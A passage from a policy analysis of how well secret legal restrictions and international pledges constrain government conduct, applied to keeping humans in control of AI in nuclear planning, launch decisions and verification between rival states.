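Yoo left in 2003, and the lawyers who took over, Jack Goldsmith and Patrick Philbin, noticed the missing section and found that the memos did not accurately describe some of what the NSA was doing. In March 2004 the Justice Department refused to certify the programme. White House officials tried to get Attorney General John Ashcroft, who was in intensive care, to sign, but he refused. Bush renewed the programme without the department's approval. The FBI director and several senior lawyers prepared to resign, and within a week Bush dropped or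 changed the activities that the lawyers thought illegal.

This happened 21 months before the public knew that the programme existed, so the lawyers had no newspaper story or court case to support them. They relied mainly on a statute that Yoo had explained away. Their victory was partial, because the warrantless interception of international calls continued. It later emerged that the department had mainly objected to the bulk collection of records about internet messages, which stopped in March 2004 and resumed that July under an order from the surveillance court.

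The New York Times revealed the interceptions in December 2005, just over four years after they began. By then the NSA had given 17 briefings to members of Congress and staff, but those present could not discuss what they had heard with most of their colleagues. In 2008 Congress largely changed the law to fit the practice, giving the government broader power to intercept international communications than Bush had claimed for the part of the programme that was public.

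### The Detainee Treatment Act

In December 2005, after photographs of abuse at Abu Ghraib prison and reports of secret CIA jails, Congress passed the Detainee Treatment Act. The act limited the military to the interrogation techniques in the Army's published field manual. It barred the rest of the government, including the CIA, from cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, which it defined by reference to the Constitution's bans on cruel punishment and unfair procedure.

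The CIA had tried to influence the wording. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) reports that the CIA briefed a few selected Republican senators that autumn, before it had briefed the full committee on the programme. On 8 November the Senate rejected a proposal for an independent commission on detainees. CIA lawyers had feared that such a commission would discover videotapes of interrogations, and the CIA destroyed the tapes on 9 November.

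The act did have some effect. The CIA's director reportedly suspended the harsher techniques in December 2005 because the agency's legal position had become uncertain. In July 2007 the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the War Crimes Act, the Detainee Treatment Act* (2007) removed the uncertainty by approving six techniques, including slapping detainees and keeping them awake for up to 96 hours at a time. Four days later the office confirmed in a letter that using a technique on a particular detainee complied with the law.

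Opinions from May 2005 had covered 13 techniques, so the list shrank by more than half, and waterboarding was no longer on it. The act was not the only reason, because a Supreme Court decision in 2006 had also exposed interrogators to possible prosecution for war crimes. The office had already decided, seven months before the act, that the six techniques met essentially the same standard. So when Congress passed what it thought was a new limit, government lawyers had an interpretation ready that let the CIA do much of what it wanted.

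The CIA last used such techniques in November 2007, according to a timeline by KEYT, a California broadcaster. The Office of Legal Counsel withdrew the 2007 opinion in June 2009, under a new president, and it became public that August. In 2015 Congress extended the field manual's limits to the CIA, and a published list like the manual's is harder to evade than a word such as "degrading".

### The Spratt-Furse ban on low-yield warheads

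In 1993 Reps. John Spratt and Elizabeth Furse, worried that a president might be more willing to use small nuclear weapons, added a clause to the annual defence act. It barred the Energy Department, which runs the weapons laboratories, from research and development that "could lead to the production" of a new nuclear weapon with a yield below five kilotons, about a third of the Hiroshima bomb's. The clause allowed work on the safety and reliability of existing warheads.

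This law is the best historical match for a ban on AI in nuclear planning, because it restricted the work of cleared experts inside secret institutions. It seems to have held for ten years, as no inquiry, leak or later declassification has revealed a forbidden programme. Officials also asked for its repeal, which suggests that it affected their work. The Bush administration told Congress in 2003 that the ban had a chilling effect, because designers could not know in advance what a line of research could lead to.

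Still, they had a reason to exaggerate, because the chilling effect was their main argument for repeal. There were also other reasons not to develop new warheads while the ban was in force. The Cold War had ended, the United States had stopped nuclear explosive tests in 1992, and the Clinton administration had little interest in new warheads. Congress repealed the ban in November 2003 but kept control of any move to engineering development, and a year later it refused to fund the laboratories' work on new concepts. The next low-yield warhead, the W76-2, entered service in late 2019 and was a modified version of an existing one. If the ban had been holding designers back, its repeal should have produced more than that.

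### Anti-satellite tests and the 400-missile floor

Under Reagan, the US Air Force developed a missile that an F-15 could launch at a satellite, and in September 1985 it used one to destroy an old American research satellite. That December Congress barred spending on further tests "against an object in space" for as long as the Soviet Union held no such tests. The administration strongly opposed the ban but obeyed it. In 1986 the Air Force fired the missile twice more, aiming at the infrared light of stars. These tests were public, and they kept to the wording of the law because the stars were beyond the missile's reach. The programme became hard to justify because the Air Force could not test the missile against a real target, and the Pentagon cancelled it in 1988.

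Nobody could have hidden a breach, because destroying a satellite leaves hundreds of pieces of debris. Soviet radars would have tracked the debris, and the Soviet government would readily have announced the satellite's destruction.

In the last case, Congress set a minimum rather than a ban. Every annual defence act since fiscal 2017 has forbidden the Air Force to deploy fewer than 400 intercontinental missiles, and the FY2026 act made the rule permanent, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*. The FY2026 act also requires the Air Force to keep all 450 of its launch sites, 50 of which are spare.

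The missiles can be counted, because their silos stand in known places on the northern plains and the United States for years exchanged data on them with Russia under an arms control treaty. But compliance shows very little about whether the law changed practice. The Air Force had already planned to keep 400 missiles when Congress made that number the minimum, so the law matters only if a later president wants fewer.

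### Comparing the cases

For the table, time to discovery runs from the start of the disputed conduct to the date when the public learned of it.

| Law | Clarity of the forbidden act | Visibility from outside | Control of money | Executive agreement | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boland ban, 1984 | Clear about military aid, unclear about White House staff | Low | Partial, since officials raised their own | No | 2 years |
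| Total Information Awareness ban, 2003 | Clear about the programme, unclear about exempt tools | Very low | Strong, with a classified exemption | No | 2 years 5 months |
| Surveillance law, 1978 | High | Very low | Not used | Until 2001 | 4 years 2 months |
| Detainee Treatment Act, 2005 | High for the military, low for the CIA | Very low | Not used | Reluctant | 2 years |
| Spratt-Furse ban, 1993 | Clear yield limit, vague "could lead to" | Low for research, high for a finished warhead | Strong | Mostly, until 2001 | No known breach |
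| Anti-satellite test ban, 1985 | High | Very high | Strong | No | No known breach |
| 400-missile floor | High | High | Strong | Yes | No known breach |

Visibility seems to matter more than whether a law restricts an object or a method. The table gives more support to the idea that bans on countable objects and visible tests hold than to the idea that bans on analysis and methods fail. Both of the highly visible limits held, but the ban on low-yield research apparently held too. The Boland ban failed even though it concerned guns and aircraft, which are easy to count. Distance and secrecy protected North's operation until a physical object gave it away.

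The surveillance law and the Boland ban both failed, despite the first's clear wording and the second's control of money. Much of the difference in compliance depended on whether the executive accepted the law. Presidents followed the surveillance law while they accepted it, but the Reagan administration complied with the test ban even though it disliked it.

These seven cases are at best suggestive evidence that visibility helps a law hold. Three of the seven laws held, including both of those that were easy to observe. If visibility made no difference, the chance of both being among the three would be 3/7 × 2/6, or one in seven. This calculation treats the cases as a random sample, which they are not.

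The discovery times also understate the delay. The four breaches took about 32 months on average to become public, but that average leaves out any breach not yet exposed. Even at that pace, a breach that began in January 2027 would become public in September 2029, under a different president. No congressional committee was the first to reveal any of the four. Two came out through leaks to reporters, one when a new administration released its predecessor's memo, and one after a plane crash. A program that ranks nuclear targets on a closed network could not be exposed by that kind of accident.

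### Why famous breaches are a biased sample

The Boland ban of October 1984 is well known because North and his colleagues broke it. When officials obey such a law, there is no scandal or inquiry, and very few papers are declassified, so breaches are over-represented among well-known cases. But some breaches stay secret, which makes the laws involved appear to have worked.

The two errors do not cancel out in any way an outsider can calculate. Let *b* be the share of laws that officials break, *e* the chance that a breach becomes public, and *k* the chance that obedience leaves a public record. The share of breaches among the cases that outsiders can study is then *be* / (*be* + (1 − *b*)*k*). With invented numbers for 200 secret restrictions, two very different governments give almost the same result:

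| | Mostly obedient government | Often disobedient government |
|---|---|---|
| Laws broken | 40 | 100 |
| Breaches that become public | 20 (half) | 10 (one in ten) |
| Laws obeyed | 160 | 100 |
| Obeyed laws with a public record | 8 (one in 20) | 5 (one in 20) |
| Breaches as a share of known cases | 71% | 67% |

The second government breaks the law two and a half times as often, yet its public record looks slightly better. So we can infer almost nothing about how often officials evade restrictions in general from their getting round four of these seven laws. For the same reason, Iran-Contra doesn't show that secret agencies generally ignore Congress, nor does the lack of scandals in nuclear planning show that planners follow the rules.

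Comparisons within a single administration or statute are more reliable, because the fame of the case cannot explain the difference in compliance. The Reagan administration faced two funding bans that it disliked, 14 months apart. It evaded the ban on funding the contras but obeyed the one on satellite tests. The obvious explanation is that it could hide contra funding but not satellite tests. It may also have mattered that Reagan cared more about the contras, and that a few White House aides can improvise in ways that the staff of an Air Force test range can't.

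The Detainee Treatment Act allows a similar comparison because it held the military to a published list of interrogation techniques and the CIA to a general standard. Government lawyers interpreted that standard permissively, while no public inquiry appears to have found that the Pentagon kept an official list of harsher techniques after 2006. For years, the provision that required at least 400 missiles also barred the Air Force from lowering their alert level. Outsiders have reported no breach of either rule, which is fairly strong evidence that the Air Force kept enough missiles but much weaker evidence that it maintained their alert level.

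### Did these laws change practice or move it?

People who think law changes secret practice can cite internal documents, which are better evidence than the absence of scandal. The CIA's cease and desist order followed directly from the 1984 ban. Hayden told the White House in 2001 that the NSA had reached the limit of its legal authority, and Justice Department lawyers forced a president to change a secret programme because of a statute. In each case, large agencies with lawyers, and officials with careers to protect, took the law seriously when nobody outside was watching.

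Evading the law was also difficult and risky. North's network had to ask foreign governments for $34 million, a third of what Congress gave the contras openly in 1986, and the operation ended in criminal trials. By this argument, STRATCOM, which has a legal staff and is used to following procedure, would be more likely to obey a restriction, as the CIA largely did in 1984, than to evade it as North did.

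The opposing argument is that the activity continues even though the named agency often stops. When the CIA left Nicaragua, the National Security Council's staff took over. Data-mining projects got new names and a new sponsor, often under the same contracts. The NSA resumed its bulk collection of internet records within months, under a court order, and the CIA resumed sleep deprivation once it had a legal opinion allowing it. These activities survived because someone powerful still wanted them and could find another office, name or legal theory for them.

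Software should be easier to move to another agency than a programme that needs airfields. If Congress barred STRATCOM from ranking targets with AI, an intelligence agency could run the same model and send STRATCOM a list of "priority sites", which planners would receive as ordinary intelligence.

On this evidence, the second argument is stronger when the president wants the activity to continue, and the first is stronger when the president is indifferent or only annoyed. AI in nuclear planning probably falls between these cases at present. Commanders want faster options, but no president has made a priority of how the staff produces them, and the White House is unlikely to intervene if a STRATCOM lawyer rejects a ranking tool. That could change quickly in a crisis or an arms race. It would help if Congress restricted the function itself, whichever agency performs it, and stated that the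 restriction applies in wartime. The surveillance law only implied that it applied in wartime, through its 15-day clause, and Yoo was able to leave that clause out.

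## What a restriction tells other governments when they cannot check it

Members of Congress struggle to learn whether STRATCOM obeys a secret rule, and officials in Beijing and Moscow can find out even less. Some supporters of legal restrictions still value them partly for their effect abroad. Guerra (2024), in *Modernizing Arms Control*, argues that a US law requiring a human in the loop would be a confidence-building measure towards China, a voluntary step that reduces suspicion without proving compliance. Congress could pass such a law without diplomatic negotiations, which had stalled over Beijing's demands about Taiwan. Guerra calls the law "essential but insufficient". Its value as a signal depends on what a Chinese official could learn from it.

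### When a promise carries information

A rival learns something from a promise only if a government that meant to break it would be less likely to make it than one that meant to keep it. Suppose Chinese officials think there is an even chance that the United States keeps AI out of launch decisions. Suppose also that a government that keeps AI out would certainly promise to do so, and that one that doesn't would make the same promise with probability *q*. After hearing the promise, the officials should put the chance that the United States keeps AI out at 1/(1 + *q*).

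If a dishonest government would always make the promise, *q* is 1 and the chance stays at 50%, so the officials have learned nothing. The chance rises to 67% if a dishonest government would make the promise half the time, and to 91% if it would do so one time in ten. The wording of the promise affects this result only if it changes how much a dishonest government would lose by making it.

The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways for a government to make a promise credible. It can sink costs by spending money or giving something up at the start, or tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it breaks the promise. A statute mostly ties hands. A president can cancel an internal policy with a memorandum, but repealing a statute takes votes in both chambers of Congress, and foreign governments would see those votes.

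But a government can evade a law without repealing it, by adopting a narrow reading in a classified legal opinion and continuing the restricted activity. It then faces consequences only if someone exposes the breach, and the four known breaches of earlier laws took about 32 months on average to become public. That is a long time for a rival deciding how many missiles to keep on alert. A statute therefore constrains open reversal fairly well but secret evasion rather weakly.

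### What Beijing could infer from three kinds of law

Section 1638, the statement of policy now in force, forbids nothing, so it would not stop a government from secretly building an automatic launch system. A Chinese reader might learn more from what the policy allows. According to Encode, it lets the military put AI into early warning and strategic communications. This is easier to believe than a promise of restraint, since the United States would not reassure anyone by falsely announcing that it planned to add AI to its warning systems.

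Other governments can learn somewhat more from a prohibition on machine launch decisions, like the one in the Senate committee's bill. To break it, the Pentagon would need engineers, lawyers and commanders to join in something plainly illegal, and any of them might disclose it. But no general has asked for such a system, so the government gives up nothing the military wants and reveals little by accepting the ban.

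Gillibrand's ban on AI in target selection would be a stronger signal because planners might lose a useful tool. Foreign governments could also watch for complaints about the ban. When the Bush administration asked Congress in 2003 to repeal the ban on low-yield warhead research, the request suggested to other governments that the ban was constraining it, though the administration had reason to exaggerate. The weakness of Gillibrand's ban is that "selection" has more than one meaning, and Chinese officials would not know which one the Pentagon's lawyers had chosen.

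Adding a reporting duty would help a rival indirectly. China could watch how members of the armed services committees behave, even though it can't read the classified reports they receive. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz has argued that opposition parties make a democracy's threats more believable because they have a motive to expose a bluff. A similar motive could make promises of restraint more believable. From January 2027, Democrats will run the committees while a Republican president runs the Pentagon, so they would have a strong motive to complain about a breach.

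The committees' silence would be modest evidence of compliance. It could also mean that the Pentagon had left the ranking tool out of its report, or that members knew of a breach and could not discuss it. Congress could provide better evidence by requiring the committees to publish one sentence a year stating whether the report arrived and whether it disclosed any breach.

Invented values of *q* illustrate the differences. Suppose a dishonest government would enact the statement of policy 95% of the time, the prohibition 70% and the prohibition with reporting 40%. A rival who was initially 50% confident that the government was honest would become 51%, 59% and 71% confident, respectively. Even after the prohibition with reporting, the rival would still see a 29% chance that the government was dishonest.

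Chinese officials might also misjudge what a law covers. The Markey-Lieu bill only barred money for certain autonomous weapon systems, but Guerra, a supporter in Washington, at one point describes it as requiring human oversight of "all processes informing and executing a nuclear launch". An analyst in Beijing could read the bill just as broadly, and might later mistake a lawful planning tool for a violation.

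According to Guerra, China worries about American surveillance and long-range weapons that could threaten its ability to retaliate after a first strike. A ban on machine launch decisions, however well drafted, does not address this worry, because a president could still order an attack on missiles that AI had helped to find. Chinese planners could therefore believe the law completely and still keep building missiles.

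China and Russia also could not easily respond with a similar law. Neither has a legislature that could plausibly stop its leader, so a statute in either country would not constrain anyone. Physical arrangements are more convincing than laws. For decades China stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles, which lent some credibility to its promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

### "Informing and executing" or "the decision to use"

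Since 2022 governments have made several promises about human control of nuclear weapons, which vary widely in scope. The United States, Britain and France made the broadest one in a joint paper for the 2022 conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to keep humans in control of, and involved in, every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, quotes these words but attributes them only to France and Britain.

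That phrase covers warning and planning as well as the launch itself, but governments' support for it has since been uneven. In February 2023 the United States included the phrase in a draft declaration on military AI that it wanted other countries to join, but the final version, published that November, left it out. In September 2024 about 60 countries endorsed a document containing the phrase at a summit in Seoul. China attended the summit but did not endorse the document.

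Two months later, on 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi met in Lima and reached a narrower agreement. According to the White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official summary made the same point.

Scharre and Depp, who had argued for such a commitment, call it a valuable first step. But "the decision to use" does not cover targeting or warning. Software could classify a radar track as a missile, rank 1,000 sites, and draft three strike options without breaking the commitment, as long as a person chose among the options. China accepted this wording soon after it declined to endorse the wider wording in the Seoul document, which suggests that the narrow scope made agreement easier, although the Seoul document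 also contained much else that China may have disliked.

India has since adopted similar language. Manish Tewari, a member of its parliament, told a UN disarmament debate on 19 October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Tewari also said that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions", but the principle India endorsed covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

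### The vote at the United Nations

The UN resolution, which Mexico proposed and the General Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025, covers much more. It "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, including those that contain AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states that have not done so to publish policies "affirming and operationalizing" that control, and to voluntarily tell other countries how they carry out these policies, as far as national security allows. The resolution is not legally binding and does not define human control.

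No nuclear-armed state voted for the United Nations resolution, which received 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

According to a January 2026 commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, the United States, Britain and France objected that the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan thought the text missed some risks and ignored differences in how nuclear states manage their systems.

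The complaint about benefits doesn't fully explain a vote against the resolution. Australia made much the same complaint but voted in favour, calling the resolution an important "demand signal", according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatically generated record. American policy on AI had also changed. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general, after supporting a similar one in 2024. It warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The American delegation raised that objection to the companion resolution, but it may also have influenced the vote on nuclear command.

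These votes are weak evidence of whether the opponents keep humans in control. Britain and France had already promised to do so, in words that the resolution quotes, yet they voted the same way as North Korea. A refusal is informative only when sincere governments would normally accept, and here several apparently refused.

RSIS concludes instead that nuclear states opposed the text because even a non-binding resolution can create expectations about their conduct. Their opposition is weak evidence that such resolutions matter. A government that thought the text harmless could have voted yes and gained good publicity, but voting no also had little downside.

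Countries without nuclear weapons have kept pressing for human control. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear states to ensure it, expressly mentioning AI in early warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026).

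### Russia's objection and the Perimeter system

Russia does not appear to have made a public pledge like those of the United States, Britain and France. Its delegate told the UN committee that the resolution was premature, and that nuclear-armed states should be the main participants in such discussions. The delegate also said that countries had no shared definition of AI or of human control, so any commitment would be speculative and open to many interpretations. The objection is convenient for Russia, but the delegate is right about the definitions.

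Russia also has the best-known example of automation in nuclear command, a system called Perimeter, often known as the "dead hand". The Soviet Union put it into service in the mid-1980s to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. Former Soviet officers and Western researchers have described how it was meant to work. In a crisis, the leadership would activate the system. Sensors would then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and the system would check whether it could still reach the high command. If it detected explosions and could not reach the high command, authority would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch special rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles.

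Outsiders learned of Perimeter only in the 1990s. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said it still existed and was on duty. Public evidence doesn't show how much of the original design remains or whether Russia has added machine learning. Guerra describes Perimeter as semi-autonomous and as an example of leaders delegating authority in advance.

Whether Perimeter would comply with a promise of human control depends on the promise's wording. If the published descriptions are right, the system has a human in the loop, because officers in the bunker take the last step. Russia could probably also promise "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" without changing the system, because leaders activate it and officers fire the rockets. The "informing and executing" formula would be harder to satisfy, because software determines whether an attack has happened and whether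 anyone is left to give orders.

A serious argument for such a system is that a leader who knows retaliation will follow in any event has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning, and can wait to find out whether the missiles are real. People who worked on Perimeter have defended it this way. But a guarantee of retaliation deters only a rival who has heard of it. Because the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, it lost much of the deterrent value while still running the risk of a malfunction.

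### What Bessent said after Shenzhen

The latest promise is also the least documented. President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, and on 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI is the administration's abbreviation for superintelligence. Bessent added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

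These sentences go further than the 2024 wording by covering more than nuclear weapons, but they are weaker in other ways. "Involved" is less demanding than "control", since an officer who clicks "accept" is involved. The first sentence presupposes that the software makes the decision. "Major" leaves out smaller operations, and the last sentence covers only the launch of an operation, so software could still interpret the warning and pick the targets. Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in these remarks, though a nuclear strike is surely a major military action.

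Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. In its account, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to columnist Catherine Thorbecke. This is a broader principle and does not describe the same promise. Fakti.bg's *Trump and Xi agree on human control over military AI* notes that Bessent did not make clear whether the two sides had agreed on a written mechanism.

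Trump and Xi were willing to put other nuclear language in writing. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that after a meeting that also included Vladimir Putin, the three leaders reaffirmed in a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". That sentence dates from a 1985 summit between Reagan and Gorbachev. The promise about AI was new and would have required negotiating definitions, so the leaders may have lacked time to put it in writing. Still, an unwritten promise constrains governments very little, because either one can later say that Bessent misdescribed it.

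The table compares the scope of the promises.

| Promise | Words that set its scope | Covers warning and targeting? | Where the words appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | "informing and executing" | Yes, where the action is critical | Joint conference paper |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No | Each government's summary |
| UN resolution, 2025 | "command, control and communications systems" | Probably, but undefined | Non-binding resolution |
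| India, 2026 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No | Speech |
| Trump and Xi, 2026 | "major military actions" | No | Television interview |

### Whether norms work without inspection

Supporters of such promises can argue that they mainly influence a country's own military rather than foreign governments. Engineers who write requirements for a new command system follow the approved policy and include a step for human approval. Instructors teach officers that a person confirms a warning. Ambitious officers don't propose an automatic launch system, because doing so would end their careers. After 20 years, no such system exists, and a leader who wanted one would need time and money to build it.

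The account is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The best evidence may be that Cotton repeated the 2022 pledge to the Senate in 2025, under a president who had not made it. This shows that STRATCOM had adopted the pledge's language, which is easier than changing its software. The auditors found that some military AI projects did not write the Pentagon's own principles into their requirements, which counts against the account. There seems to be no public study of whether training or contracts in nuclear command changed after 2022.

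Earlier promises that could not be checked have a mixed record. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without any inspectors. The United States had already given up its offensive programme, and no good evidence suggests it started another. The Soviet Union joined the same treaty and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. Western governments grasped its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Some Soviet scientists later said they had believed the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections nobody could show them they were wrong.

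The same unverified norm held in the United States, where the military had largely lost interest in biological weapons before the treaty, and failed in the Soviet Union, where leaders still wanted them. Similarly, in the domestic cases, secret restrictions held best when the president did not badly want the forbidden activity. This suggests that a norm of human control will do more to keep governments from adopting automatic launch, which commanders don't want, than to restrain the planning tools they do want.

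The main objection to unverified promises is that they create false confidence. In January 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their strategic missiles at each other's countries. This is perhaps the closest parallel to a promise about AI, because it concerned computer settings. Crews could restore the old targets within minutes, and neither side could see the other's settings. Clinton nevertheless told audiences repeatedly that no Russian missiles were pointed at American children. The agreement may have improved relations a little, but it made Americans hardly any safer.

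Too much confidence in a restriction could do damage in a crisis. Suppose software wrongly puts some Chinese missile units on alert. American officers who believe that people control every step of China's nuclear operations would interpret the alert as a deliberate threat. Officers who knew that the 2024 promise covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons might first ask whether a program had made a mistake. Complete distrust is also dangerous, because a government that expects its rival to automate may hurry to do the same. Governments should therefore trust these promises, but only on what they explicitly cover.

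### From a principle to operating rules

Some work in 2026 tries to go beyond stating the principle of human launch authority. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) argues that agreements between states must turn the principle into operational safeguards for it to mean anything. RSIS lists open questions, including what counts as oversight and how to hold anyone accountable when the systems are secret. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, is more doubtful and describes the UN resolution as a cautious step that rivalry and uneven commitments still limit.

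Signalling theory gives a reason to prefer specific operating rules to vague promises. A government can defend a vague promise of "human control" after almost any leak by saying that a person was involved somewhere. Breaches of a specific promise are easier to expose, so a dishonest government has more to lose by making one. For example, a state could declare that nobody may delegate launch authority to a machine, even if an attack has killed the leadership. One credible defector or leaked manual could expose a breach. A state could also declare that officers see infrared and radar warnings separately before any software merges them, or that nobody adds a site to a strike option during a crisis until a named person has reviewed the evidence on that site.

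Each rule would reveal something useful to an enemy. An enemy who knew that two kinds of sensor had to agree might try to blind one of them. The rule on delegation reveals the least, but an enemy could infer from it that killing the leadership might prevent retaliation, unless the state also kept human successors ready to take command. Russia would probably refuse this rule while Perimeter is on duty. Because the rule is so specific, a refusal would reveal more than Russia's vote against the UN resolution did.

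The United States and China already have a channel for discussing such rules. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng have worked on a dialogue for notifying each other's countries of AI threats, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But both men are economic officials, and neither can say what a missile crew does when its screen shows an attack. Officers from STRATCOM and China's Rocket Force would have to take part in discussing rules at this level of detail.

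## Checking compliance between rival nuclear states

Suppose officers from STRATCOM and China's Rocket Force met, and their governments then agreed that no software may select nuclear targets and no planning computer may be able to send a launch order. Each government would want evidence that the other was complying. Verification means gathering evidence that lets someone else judge whether a system's user is following a rule. Washington and Moscow verified limits on missiles for decades, but most of their methods work badly on software.

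### Why inspectors can count missiles but not programs

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian nuclear arsenals, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two sides exchanged lists of how many warheads each missile carried, and inspectors could pick one missile at short notice and count its warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the hosts could cover the warheads to protect secrets, but inspectors still had to be able to count them. A missile declared with three warheads had to show three covered shapes. Before the pandemic, the two sides made 18 visits a year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*.

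The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, after almost six years without inspections. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and President Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Russia then stopped sending data, notifications and flight-test measurements, and the United States responded in kind, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

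The Kremlin said in February 2026 that Russia and the United States both saw the need for new talks soon. The United States wanted China to take part, but China refused. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) reported that month that no negotiations on new limits were under way. Anyone negotiating inspections of nuclear software now would have no working system of missile inspections to build on.

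Software would be harder to inspect than missiles. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles that would have taken years to replace. Deleting a program doesn't prove that a state has given it up, because an engineer can easily keep a copy. Engineers can also change a program overnight, so an inspector's findings may quickly be out of date.

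Software also looks the same from outside whatever it does. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked just like it from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*), since an SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one. A server that ranks nuclear targets and a server that schedules missile repairs have no such physical difference. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched uranium, but would find no physical trace in a data centre of whether a computation was allowed.

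### When proof gives too much away

A rival's inspectors could check compliance by reading the code, but governments usually refuse this kind of access, for reasons Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, there is no deal, even though one would save both sides money.

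Their model expresses the first condition as an inequality. Leave out the discounting of future payoffs, and let *λ* be the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, *τ* the chance that monitoring catches an effort that has not yet succeeded, *G* the value of success compared with being punished, *k* the cost of the effort, and *S* the reward for compliance that an exposed cheat would lose. Cheating does not pay if

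[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The bracket is the chance that the cheating is discovered. It includes *λ* because, in the model, everyone learns of a successful effort at once. With invented values of 3 for *S*, 10 for *G* and 0.5 for *k*, and a 20% chance of success, monitoring has to catch at least 37.5% of attempts. If the chance of success rises to 30% and nothing else changes, monitoring has to catch 76%.

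Installing a program is much quicker than building a missile, so an agreement on software would need a figure like the higher one. The assumption that successful cheating becomes public also fits software poorly, because a ranking tool could run unnoticed for years. If only monitoring could expose the cheating, *λ* would drop out of the bracket, and the two thresholds would rise to 50% and 83%.

The second condition depends on what other secrets inspectors might see. A nuclear planning computer is close to the worst case, because it may hold the target list, the reliability of American weapons and the gaps in American knowledge of Chinese missiles. Even the ranking code alone would help China, which could learn what lowers a site's ranking and build decoys accordingly. China might have more to lose from being inspected, because its smaller arsenal depends more on concealment to survive a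 first strike.

Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count reliably, but not armies or air forces. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself. The INF Treaty was an exception, and the superpowers accepted its inspections only after they came to think the inspections would reveal little of military use. Coe and Vaynman chose these cases, so they don't show how often the dilemma prevents a deal, but they cover very different weapons and governments.

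In 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, but Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government would accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspections.

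Daley applies this history to monitoring the training of large AI models and finds that better technology can make agreement harder. Records that prove compliance can also reveal other information, especially to a rival who stores them and later analyses them with better AI. The inspected government therefore hands over less, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the deal use that doubt to demand more access, and the fear of spying grows again. Daley proposes "filterability", or designing the monitoring so that the inspected side can check exactly what it discloses, but admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state.

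### What the nuclear tools would show

Cold War verification relied heavily on satellites. Together with radars and listening posts, they make up what treaties call national technical means, the methods a country can use without its rival's help. These methods could detect silos, submarines under construction and missile tests. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, notes that they cannot observe AI development, which happens behind closed doors. A satellite might detect a new power line or antenna at a command bunker, but it could not detect the software running inside.

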